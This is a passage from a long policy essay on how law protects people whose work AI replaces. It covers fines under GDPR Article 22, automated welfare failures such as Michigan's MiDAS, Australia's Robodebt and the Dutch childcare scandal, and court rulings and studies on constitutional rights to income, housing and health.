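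Delay weakens the deterrent. The regulator imposed the fine four years after the period it investigated, and appeals could take several more. If Uber pays in 2028, it will be paying eight years after the middle of that period. A company that earns 8 per cent a year on its money would value €825 million paid eight years later at about €446 million. The fine would then deter the company only if the chance of having to pay were over 11 per cent. This is the Dutch authority's fourth fine against Uber, and Rijo notes that the earlier three are also unresolved, so a company in that position might well expect to postpone payment for a long time.

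The GDPR also caps fines for breaking Article 22 at 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or €20 million if that is higher. A company with revenue of €100 billion could be fined at most €4 billion. If it thinks the chance of being fined is one in ten, the expected penalty is at most €400 million, or 0.4 per cent of a year's revenue. Any violation worth more than that to the company is profitable. Leaving out a human reviewer probably isn't worth that much to most companies, but a use of AI that brings in a tenth of a company's revenue would be.

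Companies obey the law more than the calculation predicts, because it leaves out several reasons to comply. Regulators can order a company to stop using data, which may hurt it more than a fine. Bad publicity can drive away customers or recruits, and many managers prefer to obey the law. But some of these reasons depend on ordinary people being valuable to the company. Uber, for example, had to worry about drivers leaving for a competitor, a risk that a company can ignore once it no longer needs drivers.

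### What a human reviewer cannot change

Most people who lose their jobs to machines have not been subject to an automated decision in the legal sense. Article 22 covers decisions made by software about a person, but software can replace a worker without ever processing data about her. A manager at Anna's freight company compared the price of some software with her salary and chose the software. If he made that decision himself, Article 22 did not apply, and she would have learned nothing new from an explanation.

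A right to human review helps her more when she applies for benefits. A competent reviewer would see that her severance was a single payment and approve her claim. But the reviewer could do that only because the hypothetical statute already entitled her to an income. If the statute had limited support to people who had worked in the previous six months, even an honest reviewer with unlimited time would have to refuse her once she had been out of work for longer than that.

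Hiring has a similar limit. If 100 people apply for three jobs, fair software and careful review can change which three are hired, but the other 97 still don't get a job. The change matters a great deal to someone the software had rejected because of her race. Better procedures can distribute jobs more fairly, but they don't stop the number of vacancies from falling as AI takes over more work.

The drivers who sued Uber wanted to know why software had closed their accounts, and a real review might have reopened some of them. But if Uber switches to driverless cars, a manager could carefully review every driver's file, find that none had done anything wrong, and still close their accounts because the company no longer needed drivers.

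## What happened when governments automated decisions about welfare claimants?

Anna's dispute with her benefits agency is hypothetical, but government software has made similar mistakes about hundreds of thousands of real people. Welfare claimants are the closest present-day equivalent of people whose work nobody needs, since they also depend on money from others. The match is imperfect, because many claimants in these cases worked for part of the year. They also lived in democracies with independent courts, so people with less protection would probably have done worse.

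### A hearing before the money stops

The United States Supreme Court gave welfare claimants unusually strong protection in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City had been stopping people's payments before giving them a full hearing. The court ruled by five votes to three that this violated the constitutional guarantee of due process, because someone wrongly cut off may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". Before stopping a payment, the city now had to explain why and let claimants answer in person, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer, though the city did not have to pay for one. An official who had taken no part in the original decision had to decide the case.

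Due process protects property, and the judges treated welfare as something like property because a statute promised it to everyone who qualified. But legislators could still promise less. Two weeks later, in *Dandridge v. Williams*, the same court let Maryland cap a family's welfare at $250 a month however many children it had. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing and told judges to weigh the claimant's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards against the cost to the government.

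In 1996 Congress went further by replacing the main welfare programme for families with grants to the states, limiting most families to five years of federally funded aid, and stating in the law that it entitled no individual to assistance. A state's own rules can still create an entitlement, and some courts have required hearings on that basis. But a family whose five years have run out gains little from a hearing, since the only question is whether the agency counted the time correctly. Congress also barred federally funded legal aid organisations from bringing class actions, in which one case decides the claims of a whole group.

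### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan's unemployment agency started using a $47 million system called MiDAS in October 2013, 43 years after the *Goldberg* decision. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with what employers had reported. It also spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, so a person who lost her job halfway through a quarter could appear to have earned wages while claiming benefits. The agency then sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer checked. If she did not reply within ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest, and the agency took it from wages and tax refunds.

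The state reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and reversed 93 per cent of them. The usual estimate, which includes cases in which staff played some part, is that the agency falsely accused about 40,000 people.

A trade union and several claimants sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year, and in a 2017 settlement it agreed to review past cases. It refunded about $21 million. Other claimants brought a class action under the due process clause of Michigan's own constitution, because the agency had taken their money without proper notice or a chance to respond. The state argued that they had sued too late and that it did not have to pay damages for violating its constitution. Michigan's supreme court rejected the second argument in July 2022, and the state agreed to pay $20 million that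 October, nine years after it switched MiDAS on. The right to a hearing had not stopped the agency from taking claimants' money, but it gave them a strong claim afterwards.

### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme made much the same error on a larger scale. Benefits there depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year or period of employment. The scheme's software divided that income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the claimant had reported at the time.

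Suppose a student had no job for the first half of a year and correctly reported earning nothing. She then stopped claiming benefits and earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the second half, but her employer gave the whole year as her period of employment. The program spreads her pay over 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. If that income would have cancelled a fortnightly benefit of $500, the program calculates a debt of 13 × $500, or $6,500. A 10 per cent penalty brings it to $7,150, although she owes nothing.

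The government later held a royal commission, a public inquiry that can demand documents and testimony. According to its overview, in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), staff reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year before the scheme and could ask employers for exact pay records. From September 2016, the Department of Human Services sent 20,000 letters a week and left claimants to disprove the figures. Some debts went back five years, though the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

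The Australian government asserted at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Some people killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and the latest settlement, in 2026, includes payments for people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death.

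### Four years to stop it, thirteen to pay for it

Existing law already gave claimants grounds to challenge Robodebt. The Social Security Act based benefits on actual fortnightly income, and government lawyers had pointed this out in late 2014, before the scheme began. But the proposal to Cabinet did not mention income averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

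Some claimants won appeals to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal because its members held that an average could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept using averages for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions. The department never used its right to appeal them to a higher level, which the University of Sydney (2023) describes as "gaming" the tribunal.

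The government also avoided a ruling in the first Federal Court test case, which Madeleine Masterton brought in February 2019, by cancelling her debt before the hearing. The second test case almost ended the same way. Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) describes how Deanna Amato discovered that the government had taken her entire tax refund of $1,709.87. Centrelink, the government's benefits service, had sent eight letters to her old address. It later refunded her money but refused to pay the $92 in interest, and the University of Sydney credits that refusal with allowing the case to continue.

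In November 2019, the government accepted a court declaration that averaged income alone could not establish Amato's debt, and it stopped raising debts on that basis. A class action began the same month, mainly on the ground of unjust enrichment, meaning that the government had kept money it had no right to. In May 2020, the government's chief legal adviser warned that it was bound to lose on this claim, and the government promised refunds. It also agreed to pay $112 million in a settlement approved in 2021. The judge thought the officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful. He preferred to explain what happened as a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy, according to the summary in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

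That evidence emerged only after the government lost an election. The new government set up the royal commission in August 2022 and had to give the commission over 958,000 documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The claimants could now allege misfeasance in public office. This requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or recklessly ignored the possibility, and that they knew people would suffer or did not care. The government agreed to a second settlement, of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation, and Beach approved it in June 2026.

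Most people who choose a fixed payment will get $1,750 or $1,000. Others can ask for an individual assessment, with compensation for psychiatric illness capped at $50,000. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of those payments, thirteen years after the scheme's first debts. SBS reports that about 125,000 people registered, under a fifth of the roughly 648,000 in the original class action. Some of the others would not have qualified. But people did not have to register for the first settlement, and one objector warned that poor and vulnerable people were unlikely to realise that they had to register for this one.

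Few officials have faced serious consequences. In March 2026, Australia's anti-corruption commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC (2026)). A former deputy secretary had intentionally misled an ombudsman who investigates complaints about government, and a former general manager had misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission, according to Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). The commission cleared the other four of corruption, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that the commission referred nobody for criminal charges.

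### Two Dutch cases

In the Netherlands, parents received childcare allowances in advance and had to account for them later. The tax authority reclaimed a whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros, even for small errors such as a missing signature. From 2013, it used a program to score applications for risk, and Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that lacking Dutch nationality raised a parent's score. Olivier De Schutter, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, wrote in *Far-right populism and the future of social protection* (2025) that the authority wrongly accused 26,000 parents, many of them of immigrant origin, between 2005 and 2019. Officials have since recognised over 40,000 parents as victims.

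The software helped choose whom to investigate, but the all-or-nothing rule caused much of the harm. A careful human reviewer who applied that rule would have ruined the same family. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the rule for years. In October 2019, it reinterpreted the same statute and decided that the authority could reduce a repayment in proportion to the error. Parents could then rely on a legal ground that, on this reading, the statute had always provided.

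Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, had been fighting these cases since 2014. Two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws forced the authority to release information, and in December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair "unprecedented injustice". The government offered each wronged parent at least €30,000 and resigned in January 2021, about fifteen years after the first cases. But the prime minister's party came first in the election two months later, and he stayed in office. Many parents with larger losses waited several more years for full compensation.

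Dutch campaigners were much quicker to stop SyRI, a system that combined government records on matters such as work, benefits, tax, housing and debt to flag people who might be committing fraud. A 2014 law authorised the system, and officials used it in poor neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups sued in March 2018, and the Hague District Court ruled against the government in February 2020, relying on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the government had kept the risk model secret, so the judges could not check whether the intrusion was justified or whether the system discriminated. They did not need to decide whether a risk score was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

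The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. Nobody received compensation. The exact number of people affected is unknown because the law did not require officials to tell residents that the system had analysed their data. Most of those residents did not know, so they could not have sued. The organisations could sue on the public's behalf without waiting for an injured claimant, which probably saved years.

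### The UN's warnings and newer cases

Philip Alston, who had worried in 1984 that the UN was recognising rights too easily, later became its special rapporteur on extreme poverty. In his 2019 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights*, he warned about what he called the digital welfare state. According to Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute, he drew on visits to Britain and the United States and 60 submissions from 34 countries, and concluded that governments were using technology to "surveil, target, harass and punish" poor people. He suspected that they wanted to cut spending, watch people and make money for private companies, according to a UN press release that Scoop (2019) republished. He thought governments risked "stumbling zombie-like into a digital welfare dystopia" unless they changed course.

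His successor, De Schutter, quoted the phrase "digital welfare dystopia" in 2025 and added, "This is it." One of his examples is France's family benefits agency, which ran algorithms on the personal data of over 32 million people to look for possible abuse. Single-parent households made up 16 per cent of its beneficiaries but 36 per cent of its investigations. Single parents might make more reporting errors in a complicated system, so the gap alone does not prove discrimination, but an agency that uses such software should have to explain it. De Schutter also points out that the number of countries with social registries, databases that help decide who qualifies for support, rose from 23 in 2013 to 60 in 2022. Many of these countries have fewer lawyers and weaker courts than Australia.

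Both rapporteurs looked for failures, so their reports do not measure how often automated welfare goes wrong. Some of De Schutter's examples also have little to do with algorithms. Britain made over 134,000 families repay an allowance for carers because they had earned more than £151 a week, and he attributes this to people not knowing about the limit. Software can also help claimants. A program that compares tax and benefit records could look for people the government has underpaid, if ministers asked for that.

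Newer cases suggest governments have learned only part of the lesson. In 2025, Britain's tax authority stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families after travel records suggested they had left the country permanently. Many had only been on holiday. Some from Northern Ireland had flown home through Dublin, so British records showed them leaving but not returning. After journalists reported this, the authority apologised and said it would let families respond before stopping their payments, which is roughly what *Goldberg* had required 55 years earlier. This time the correction took only months, perhaps because the families could easily prove where they lived.

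An Australian ombudsman found in 2025 that automated processes had unlawfully cancelled over 1,000 people's welfare payments in two years, theregisterau reports in *Government to Pay $548.5 Million in New RoboDebt Settlement*. By then, the government had accepted all 56 of the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

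### Why winning a case was not enough

Individual appeals often worked for the person who appealed, but a department with hundreds of thousands of debts to collect could lose a few hundred appeals and keep the rest of the money. Tribunal decisions began to threaten Robodebt itself in 2018, when one member relied on a published article by Carney, a former tribunal member. The decision and the article together prompted officials to ask a law firm whether averaging was legal. The firm's draft advice said it was not, but officials left the advice in draft and did nothing.

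Watchdogs were also easy to mislead. The ombudsman who examined Robodebt in 2017 depended largely on what two departments told him. They gave him a weak legal opinion in favour of averaging and a false explanation of earlier advice against it. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful, so his investigation probably helped to keep it going. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a legal duty to help the ombudsman, publication of important tribunal decisions and a body to audit automated decisions. It also recommended that officials stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows collection.

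That last proposal might have the largest effect on how a government behaves. While a government holds the money, each year of delay hurts claimants more than it hurts the government. If it has to keep paying until it wins, it has a reason to get the facts right early. But some people will receive money they are not entitled to and spend it before the hearing, as the judges in *Goldberg* accepted.

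Human staff did not stop the scheme either. Colleen Taylor, who worked on Robodebt cases, warned the head of her department in early 2017 that it was treating people unfairly, but it ran for almost three more years. Her experience weakens the argument in *Position* that human clerks act as a check on cruel instructions. Staff like her did later give the royal commission valuable evidence, whereas software doing their work would have kept records but might not have raised objections.

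### Who acted for the claimants

Claimants complained, told reporters what had happened to them and put their names on lawsuits, but nearly everything else they needed came from people who had jobs and the backing of institutions. Legal aid lawyers on public salaries ran both Robodebt test cases. Gordon Legal took the class action on a no-win, no-fee basis, and the judge who approved the first settlement doubted that anyone could have brought it without that arrangement. In Michigan a union helped, because people on unemployment insurance have usually just lost a job.

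Private lawyers and investors need cases in which they can recover a large sum. The company that helped finance the challenge to the first Robodebt settlement received $35 million from the second. Such a business would have little interest in one person whose agency wrongly refused her €1,200 a month, or in a group whose members had each lost less than it would cost to find them.

The legal grounds also worked best for people who had money the government could take. Unjust enrichment required the government to have received money, so people who had paid none of their Robodebt got only its cancellation from the first settlement. Michigan's claimants sued over seized wages and tax refunds. A person who has not earned for ten years has neither, and the agency can harm her by not paying her benefits. She would need a claim to the unpaid benefit, which depends on what the legislature has promised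 her.

Politicians gained little by defending claimants. Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the commission concluded that attacking people on welfare was "easy populism" for both sides of politics, even though there was very little fraud. Defending claimants might become more popular if most voters needed support themselves. But De Schutter cites research that people participate less in politics when they must meet conditions to keep their benefits, so a government could reduce some of the pressure from voters by attaching conditions to payments.

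AI may make legal help much cheaper. A program could read a debt notice, spot the averaging and draft an appeal for each of Robodebt's 433,000 targets, including people who would never have approached a lawyer. The department could ignore the principle behind a few hundred rulings, but 433,000 appeals would have been much harder to handle. The tribunal would have struggled too, unless it could decide the appeals together or suspend the debts until it had ruled.

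## Have rights to income, housing and health changed what people receive?

A fair hearing helps a claimant only if the law entitles her to something. Governments have promised people income, housing and health care in various forms for centuries, and since the 1990s courts in several countries have ordered them to keep those promises. Some of these orders benefited millions of people, but others did little even for the people who won the cases.

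### From poor relief to a treaty

England's Poor Law of 1601 required each parish to tax local property and support people who could not support themselves. From 1834, the government wanted parishes to help able-bodied people only inside workhouses, where officials deliberately kept conditions worse than those of the poorest labourer. A man who accepted poor relief also lost his vote, a rule that Parliament abolished in 1918. In an economy without jobs, a similar rule would take the vote from most people, because they would need public support once they lost their wages.

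Germany's chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced compulsory insurance instead, against sickness in 1883, accidents in 1884, and disability and old age in 1889. Contributions from workers and employers paid for most of it, so people could claim the benefits as something they had earned. Bismarck hoped to win workers over from the socialists, whose organisations he had banned in 1878. Oman's rulers later spent oil money for a similar reason, to win people over from an insurgency. Bismarck's insurance was far less humiliating than the workhouse, but it covered only people who had been employed.

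Social rights became common in constitutions only after the Second World War, though *Realizing Social Rights* (Rosevear 2017) traces the first to Haiti's constitution of 1805, which required a public school in each military division. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 declared that everyone has a right to an adequate standard of living, and to security in unemployment, sickness, old age "or other lack of livelihood in circumstances beyond his control". That wording covers people whose work a machine now does, even if they have never paid into an insurance fund.

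The ICESCR turned these promises into treaty duties in 1966. It includes rights to social security, food, housing and the highest attainable standard of health. China ratified it in 2001. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it, so it does not bind the country where many of the largest AI companies are based. National constitutions have also added such rights. By 2012, 81 per cent included a right to education, 71 per cent a right to health care, 63 per cent a right to social security and 39 per cent a right to housing (Chilton and Versteeg, 2017, *Rights without Resources*).

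### How much a government has to do

Lawyers usually divide a government's duties under these rights into respecting, protecting and fulfilling them. A government fails to respect the right to housing if it bulldozes people's homes. It fails to protect the right if it lets a private landlord evict them unlawfully, and fails to fulfil the right if it never builds or pays for homes that poor people can afford. People whose work AI makes unnecessary would depend mainly on the duty to fulfil, which costs the most and is the hardest for a court to define.

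No poor country could provide good health care and housing for everyone at once, so the ICESCR requires progressive realisation. Each state must take steps towards the full right, using the maximum of its available resources. A state can fall short without breaking the treaty, but it must keep improving and have a strong justification for any step backwards.

It is difficult to tell whether a government is doing enough, because a poor country that tries hard may still have worse schools than a rich one that doesn't. Kaletski, Minkler and colleagues (2014), in *Does Constitutionalizing Economic and Social Rights Promote their Fulfillment?*, use an index that deals with this by comparing each country with the best result that any country has achieved at a similar income:

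score = 100 × (the country's result ÷ the best result at that income)

Suppose 72 per cent of children in a country finish primary school, and the best countries at its income level manage 90 per cent. Its score is 80. If the country grows richer, and the best countries at its new income level manage 96 per cent, its score drops to 75 unless more of its children finish school. Under progressive realisation, a government's duty grows with its resources, which is useful for people who expect AI to make their country much richer. The treaty is less clear about how heavily a government has to tax private wealth before it can claim that it has run out of money.

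The other main doctrine is the minimum core. In 1990, the UN committee that monitors the ICESCR said that every state must provide at least essential food and basic health care, shelter and schooling. A state that falls short must show that it made every effort to use all the resources it had. This gives judges a firmer standard than "keep improving", but they still have to decide what counts as basic. South Africa's judges have declined to do that, while Germany's have developed a minimum of their own.

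### South Africa's housing and HIV cases

South Africa's 1996 constitution contains rights to housing, health care, food, water and social security that courts can enforce. Section 27 entitles people who cannot support themselves to "appropriate social assistance", and it requires the state to take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to fulfil this right over time.

In 1999, about 900 people, more than half of them children, were living under plastic sheeting on a sports field near Cape Town after officials had evicted them from private land. The case that followed was named after one of them, Irene Grootboom. In October 2000, the Constitutional Court ruled that the government's housing programme was unreasonable because it built permanent homes but did nothing for people who needed shelter immediately. The judges would not define a minimum core, the basic level of housing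 that the state must provide, because they thought people's needs varied too much and they lacked the information.

The court declared what the constitution required, but it set no deadline and did not supervise the government afterwards. Grootboom was still waiting for a house when she died in 2008. The ruling did help others, as the state introduced an emergency housing programme in 2004 and courts later relied on the ruling to stop evictions that would have left people homeless.

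The Treatment Action Campaign, a group demanding HIV medicine, got a much faster result. A single dose of nevirapine for mother and baby greatly reduced the risk that the baby would catch HIV at birth. The manufacturer had offered to supply the drug free for five years, but the government limited it to two research sites in each province. In July 2002, the Constitutional Court ordered the government to lift the restriction without delay and let public hospitals and clinics use the drug where doctors thought it appropriate. When one province held back, the campaign started contempt proceedings. By 2010, a national survey found that about 3.5 per cent of babies born to mothers with HIV had caught it by around six weeks of age. Without treatment, the figure would have been several times higher. Better drugs explain part of the later improvement.

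Nevirapine cost the government very little, and anyone could check whether a clinic had it, including the campaign's branches across the country. Grootboom's neighbours needed houses, which are expensive and slow to build, and they had no comparable organisation.

### Germany's subsistence minimum

Germany's constitution has no list of social rights, but its Federal Constitutional Court derived a right to a minimum income from human dignity and the principle that Germany is a social state. In February 2010, it examined the basic allowance for people without enough to live on, which was then €359 a month for a single adult. The judges did not think this was obviously too little, but they found that legislators had departed without good reason from their own method of calculating it, and had set young children's allowances at 60 per cent of an adult's without studying what children need.

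The court gave parliament until the end of the year to do the calculation properly. The new adult rate was €364, only €5 higher, although children also got help with school meals, trips and clubs. In 2014, the court accepted the new method. German legislators have to show how they calculate the benefit, but if they do so competently, they keep a good deal of control over the amount.

The court went further for asylum seekers in 2012. Parliament had not raised their allowance since 1993, and the judges found it plainly inadequate. The judges set higher interim payments, raising a single adult's allowance by about half. Asylum seekers could not vote, and the law kept many of them out of work. The ruling is some of the best evidence that a court can protect people with little economic or political power, at least where officials obey court rulings.

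Job centres used to cut the allowance by 30 per cent if a claimant broke a rule, such as by refusing a training course, and by 60 per cent for a second breach within a year. For a third, they could stop it completely, including the rent. In November 2019 the court struck down cuts of more than 30 per cent, partly because the government had little evidence that they worked. It still allowed the state to withdraw the whole allowance from someone who refused, without good reason, a real and reasonable job that would have let her support herself.

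Later governments have built on that exception. A reform the cabinet approved in December 2025, planned mainly for July 2026, lets job centres impose a 30 per cent cut for three months after a first breach. Someone who refuses a job can lose their whole living allowance for at least a month, though the state keeps paying their rent. Someone who misses three appointments in a row can eventually lose everything, including rent payments. This last rule is harder to reconcile with the 2019 judgment, because missing an appointment is not the same as turning down a wage, though supporters argue that someone who never turns up may not need the money.

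In an economy with very few jobs, the exception for refusing work would rarely apply. But a government could still require people to attend courses and appointments, and penalise them if they didn't, even after the courses had stopped leading to jobs.

### Colombia's health ruling

Colombians can ask any judge to protect a fundamental right through a procedure called the *tutela*. They do not need a lawyer, and the judge has to decide within ten days. By 2008, they were bringing about 143,000 of these cases a year over health care, often because an insurer had refused a treatment it already owed them. Colombia had two public insurance schemes, and the one for people too poor to contribute covered far fewer treatments than the one people with formal jobs paid into.

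In July 2008, the Constitutional Court combined 22 individual cases in a judgment known as T-760 and ordered changes to the whole system. The government had to give both schemes the same benefits, starting with children, and keep the list of treatments up to date. The court monitored progress for years. The government equalised the schemes for children by 2010 and for adults by mid-2012, which was expensive. Meanwhile, it had declared a state of emergency over health finances, but the court struck the declaration down.

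For redundant workers, T-760 is probably the most encouraging of these rulings, because it largely stopped good medical coverage from depending on having a formal job. It did not end the refusals, however. The number of health cases fell at first but exceeded 200,000 in 2019.

The legal scholar David Landau, cited by Chilton and Versteeg, found that individual *tutela* cases in Colombia tended to direct money towards people who could afford to go to court. When judges order treatment for one patient at a time, they favour those who ask, and better-off people tend to ask more often. Orders that change the rules for everyone, like T-760, avoid much of this problem, but Landau found that courts rarely make them.

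### A grant for adults without jobs

South Africa's latest major case concerns people in much the same position as workers made redundant by AI would be. They are of working age and mostly able to work, but there are no jobs for them. The country already had grants for children, older people and disabled people. In May 2020, the government added the Social Relief of Distress grant for unemployed adults aged 18 to 59, as a temporary response to the pandemic. It was R350 a month and is now R370, or about $23. Most of the history that follows comes from Twala (2025), *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*.

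In April 2022, the government moved the grant into ordinary welfare law. It also cut the monthly income limit from R595 to R350, accepted only online applications, and gave automated bank account checks priority over other evidence. Between March and April, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The campaign group Black Sash sued, and in a settlement the government raised the limit to R624, the official food poverty line at the time (the amount a person needs to buy enough food).

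The software checks each applicant against government databases, including those on tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also checks with her bank how much money has come into her account, but has no information about what the money was for. Suppose a woman with no income shares an account with her family, and her brother deposits R900 for his children's school uniforms. The software counts the R900 as her income and rejects her application. She could appeal, but the rules did not let her submit new evidence, so the tribunal would see the same deposit without an explanation.

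Wrongful rejections seem to have been very common. In 2021, researchers at the University of Cape Town estimated that out-of-date databases could cause 4.5 million of the 13 million people who qualified, or 35 per cent, to be rejected. The campaigners who brought the case later cited an error rate of 33 per cent and said that 99 per cent of appeals failed, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). The campaigners' figures come from one side of a lawsuit, but the government accepted in court that its databases were unreliable.

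The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, started the case in July 2023, and 79 applicants gave the institute sworn statements in support. The National Treasury replied that any government handing out public money has to check who is entitled to it. The government was already spending R250 billion a year on grants, or 12.3 per cent of its main budget, while borrowing heavily. The Treasury considered the bank check the most reliable income test available on this scale. The government also argued that people without smartphones could borrow one from a friend, a relative or their chief.

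In January 2025, Twala ruled against the government on almost every point. He ordered it to:

- accept applications at its offices as well as online;
- count only regular income and support that the applicant has a legal right to receive, and ignore gifts and one-off payments;
- stop relying on the database and bank checks;
- let people submit new evidence when they appeal;
- pay everyone it had approved, even if that year's budget ran out.

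The last point mattered in practice, because between 10 and 15 per cent of approved applicants were not getting their money each month. Twala's definition of income would also have settled Anna's dispute over her severance pay. He reached these results mainly through the rights to social assistance and equality, and did not need a separate right against automated decisions.

He was more cautious about the amount. He found that the R370 grant and the R624 income limit were unconstitutional because the government had let inflation erode them and had tied neither to the cost of food. But he thought setting new figures was a job for ministers, so he gave them four months to produce a plan for raising both. The government had asked for about two years.

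Some of his reasoning is open to challenge. He concluded that officials had designed the checks to keep eligible people out and save money. The government did estimate that 18.3 million people qualified and then budget for only 10.5 million, which is hard to defend but does not prove what the designers of each check intended. He also agreed that some safeguards against fraud were necessary, yet his order left the agency with little more than applicants' own declarations and a questionnaire. A better order might have let the agency use the bank check to decide whom to question, but not to refuse anyone.

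In March 2025, Twala allowed the government to appeal the whole judgment. An appeal normally suspends an order like this one, so the old rules have stayed in place. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 (Damons 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). One judge asked why the agency's offices could not help "people without the means to even buy a cellphone". The agency's lawyer answered that about 15 million people were on the system and that human processing would cause "administrative paralysis".

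The Treasury told the appeal judges that complying could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, or 37 to 56 per cent of the R250 billion it was spending on grants. The campaigners' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, objected that this was the maximum cost, and that his clients wanted gradual increases. The R20 rise in 2024, for example, cost about R2 billion a year for 8.5 million people, less than 1 per cent of the grants budget.

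Cost may explain why this case has been harder to win than earlier ones. Nevirapine was free, and Germany's recalculation added €5 to an adult's monthly allowance. In 2004, South Africa's Constitutional Court extended grants to permanent residents who were not citizens, which would raise spending on grants by less than 2 per cent even on the government's high estimate. Courts do sometimes order much larger spending, as in Colombia's health ruling. But an income for everyone AI had made redundant would cost more than any of these.

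*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the appeal court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. About 8 million people were receiving the grant of R370. This is 43 per cent of the current food poverty line of R855, down from 56 per cent when the grant was R350 and the line was R624. After the High Court judgment, *Where social and economic justice meet* (Winchester, 2025) said that over 18 million of South Africa's poorest people had "breathed a sigh of relief", but nearly two years later the judgment has not raised anyone's payment.

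The court case has even given the government a reason to delay. The social development department has finished drafting a permanent policy on income support, but the Treasury insisted that it wait for the appeal ruling. The cabinet had sent back an earlier draft in 2024, asking for stronger links to employment even though the grant is for people who cannot find jobs. Meanwhile, the government has extended the existing grant to March 2028.

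The lawsuit may have helped indirectly. The R20 rise came after the government had told the court that it could not afford any increase. But the rise also took effect eight weeks before a national election, which explains it at least as well. Twala quoted an earlier judgment about a city that kept revising its free water policy while residents were suing it. The residents lost, but the judges thought that having to defend the policy in public had improved it.

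### What happens across many countries

These cases are not a fair sample, because lawyers write about the most striking ones. Economists and political scientists have tried to measure the average effect of putting social rights into a constitution. Of their studies, *Do Social Rights Affect Social Outcomes?* (Bjørnskov and Mchangama, 2019) covers the longest period and has the most pessimistic findings.

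| Study | Countries and years | How it compares them | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilton and Versteeg | Up to 178 countries for education, 1970–2012; up to 182 for health, 1995–2012 | Matches similar countries with and without the right | No meaningful rise in spending |
| Kaletski and colleagues | Countries outside the rich OECD group, at one point in time | Compares countries with each other, allowing for other differences | Health scores 13 per cent higher where the constitution's wording is enforceable |
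| Rosevear | 195 countries, 2000–2015 | Allows for economic, political and population differences | More public spending on health; mixed or weak results otherwise |
| Bjørnskov and Mchangama | 160 countries, 1960–2010 | Follows countries before and after they adopt the right | No reliable benefit; some harm to education, inflation and civil rights |

Countries that adopt a right to health may already differ from those that don't. Chilton and Versteeg made the most careful attempt to account for this. They paired each case with a similar one that lacked the right, using factors such as income, democracy and the share of people over 65. They also used the presence or absence of 87 rights in each country's constitution to estimate how likely it was to adopt the right. A right to education was associated with extra spending of 0.031 per cent of GDP, with a margin of error of about 0.11 percentage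 points, so the true effect could easily be zero.

That result is a little less conclusive than it looks. Their model predicts each year's spending partly from the previous year's, so 0.031 is the extra push in a single year. If the push continued, education spending would eventually settle at a level higher by about half a per cent of GDP:

0.031 ÷ (1 − 0.934) = 0.47

The study is therefore better at ruling out a large, quick rise than a slow one. But its other methods also found no increase, and neither school enrolment nor life expectancy improved. Who benefits can also change without any change in total spending. For example, a government that moved money from city hospitals to rural clinics would spend the same amount and might save many more lives.

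Kaletski and colleagues found their strongest result for health, where countries with enforceable wording scored 9.55 points higher on the index described earlier. Overall scores were also higher at first, but that difference disappeared once they accounted for region. They found no link for housing or for the right to work, which the index measures as the share of people living above $2 a day. The study's main weakness is that it looked at each country only once, so the health result may simply reflect that countries with good health systems are more willing to promise health care.

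Kaletski and colleagues also had to judge from the text whether a clause was enforceable, and experts disagree about that. They classified Chile's right to health as enforceable and Albania's as only a goal, while another research team did the reverse. When Kaletski and colleagues used that team's data, the result for health disappeared and only the one for education remained.

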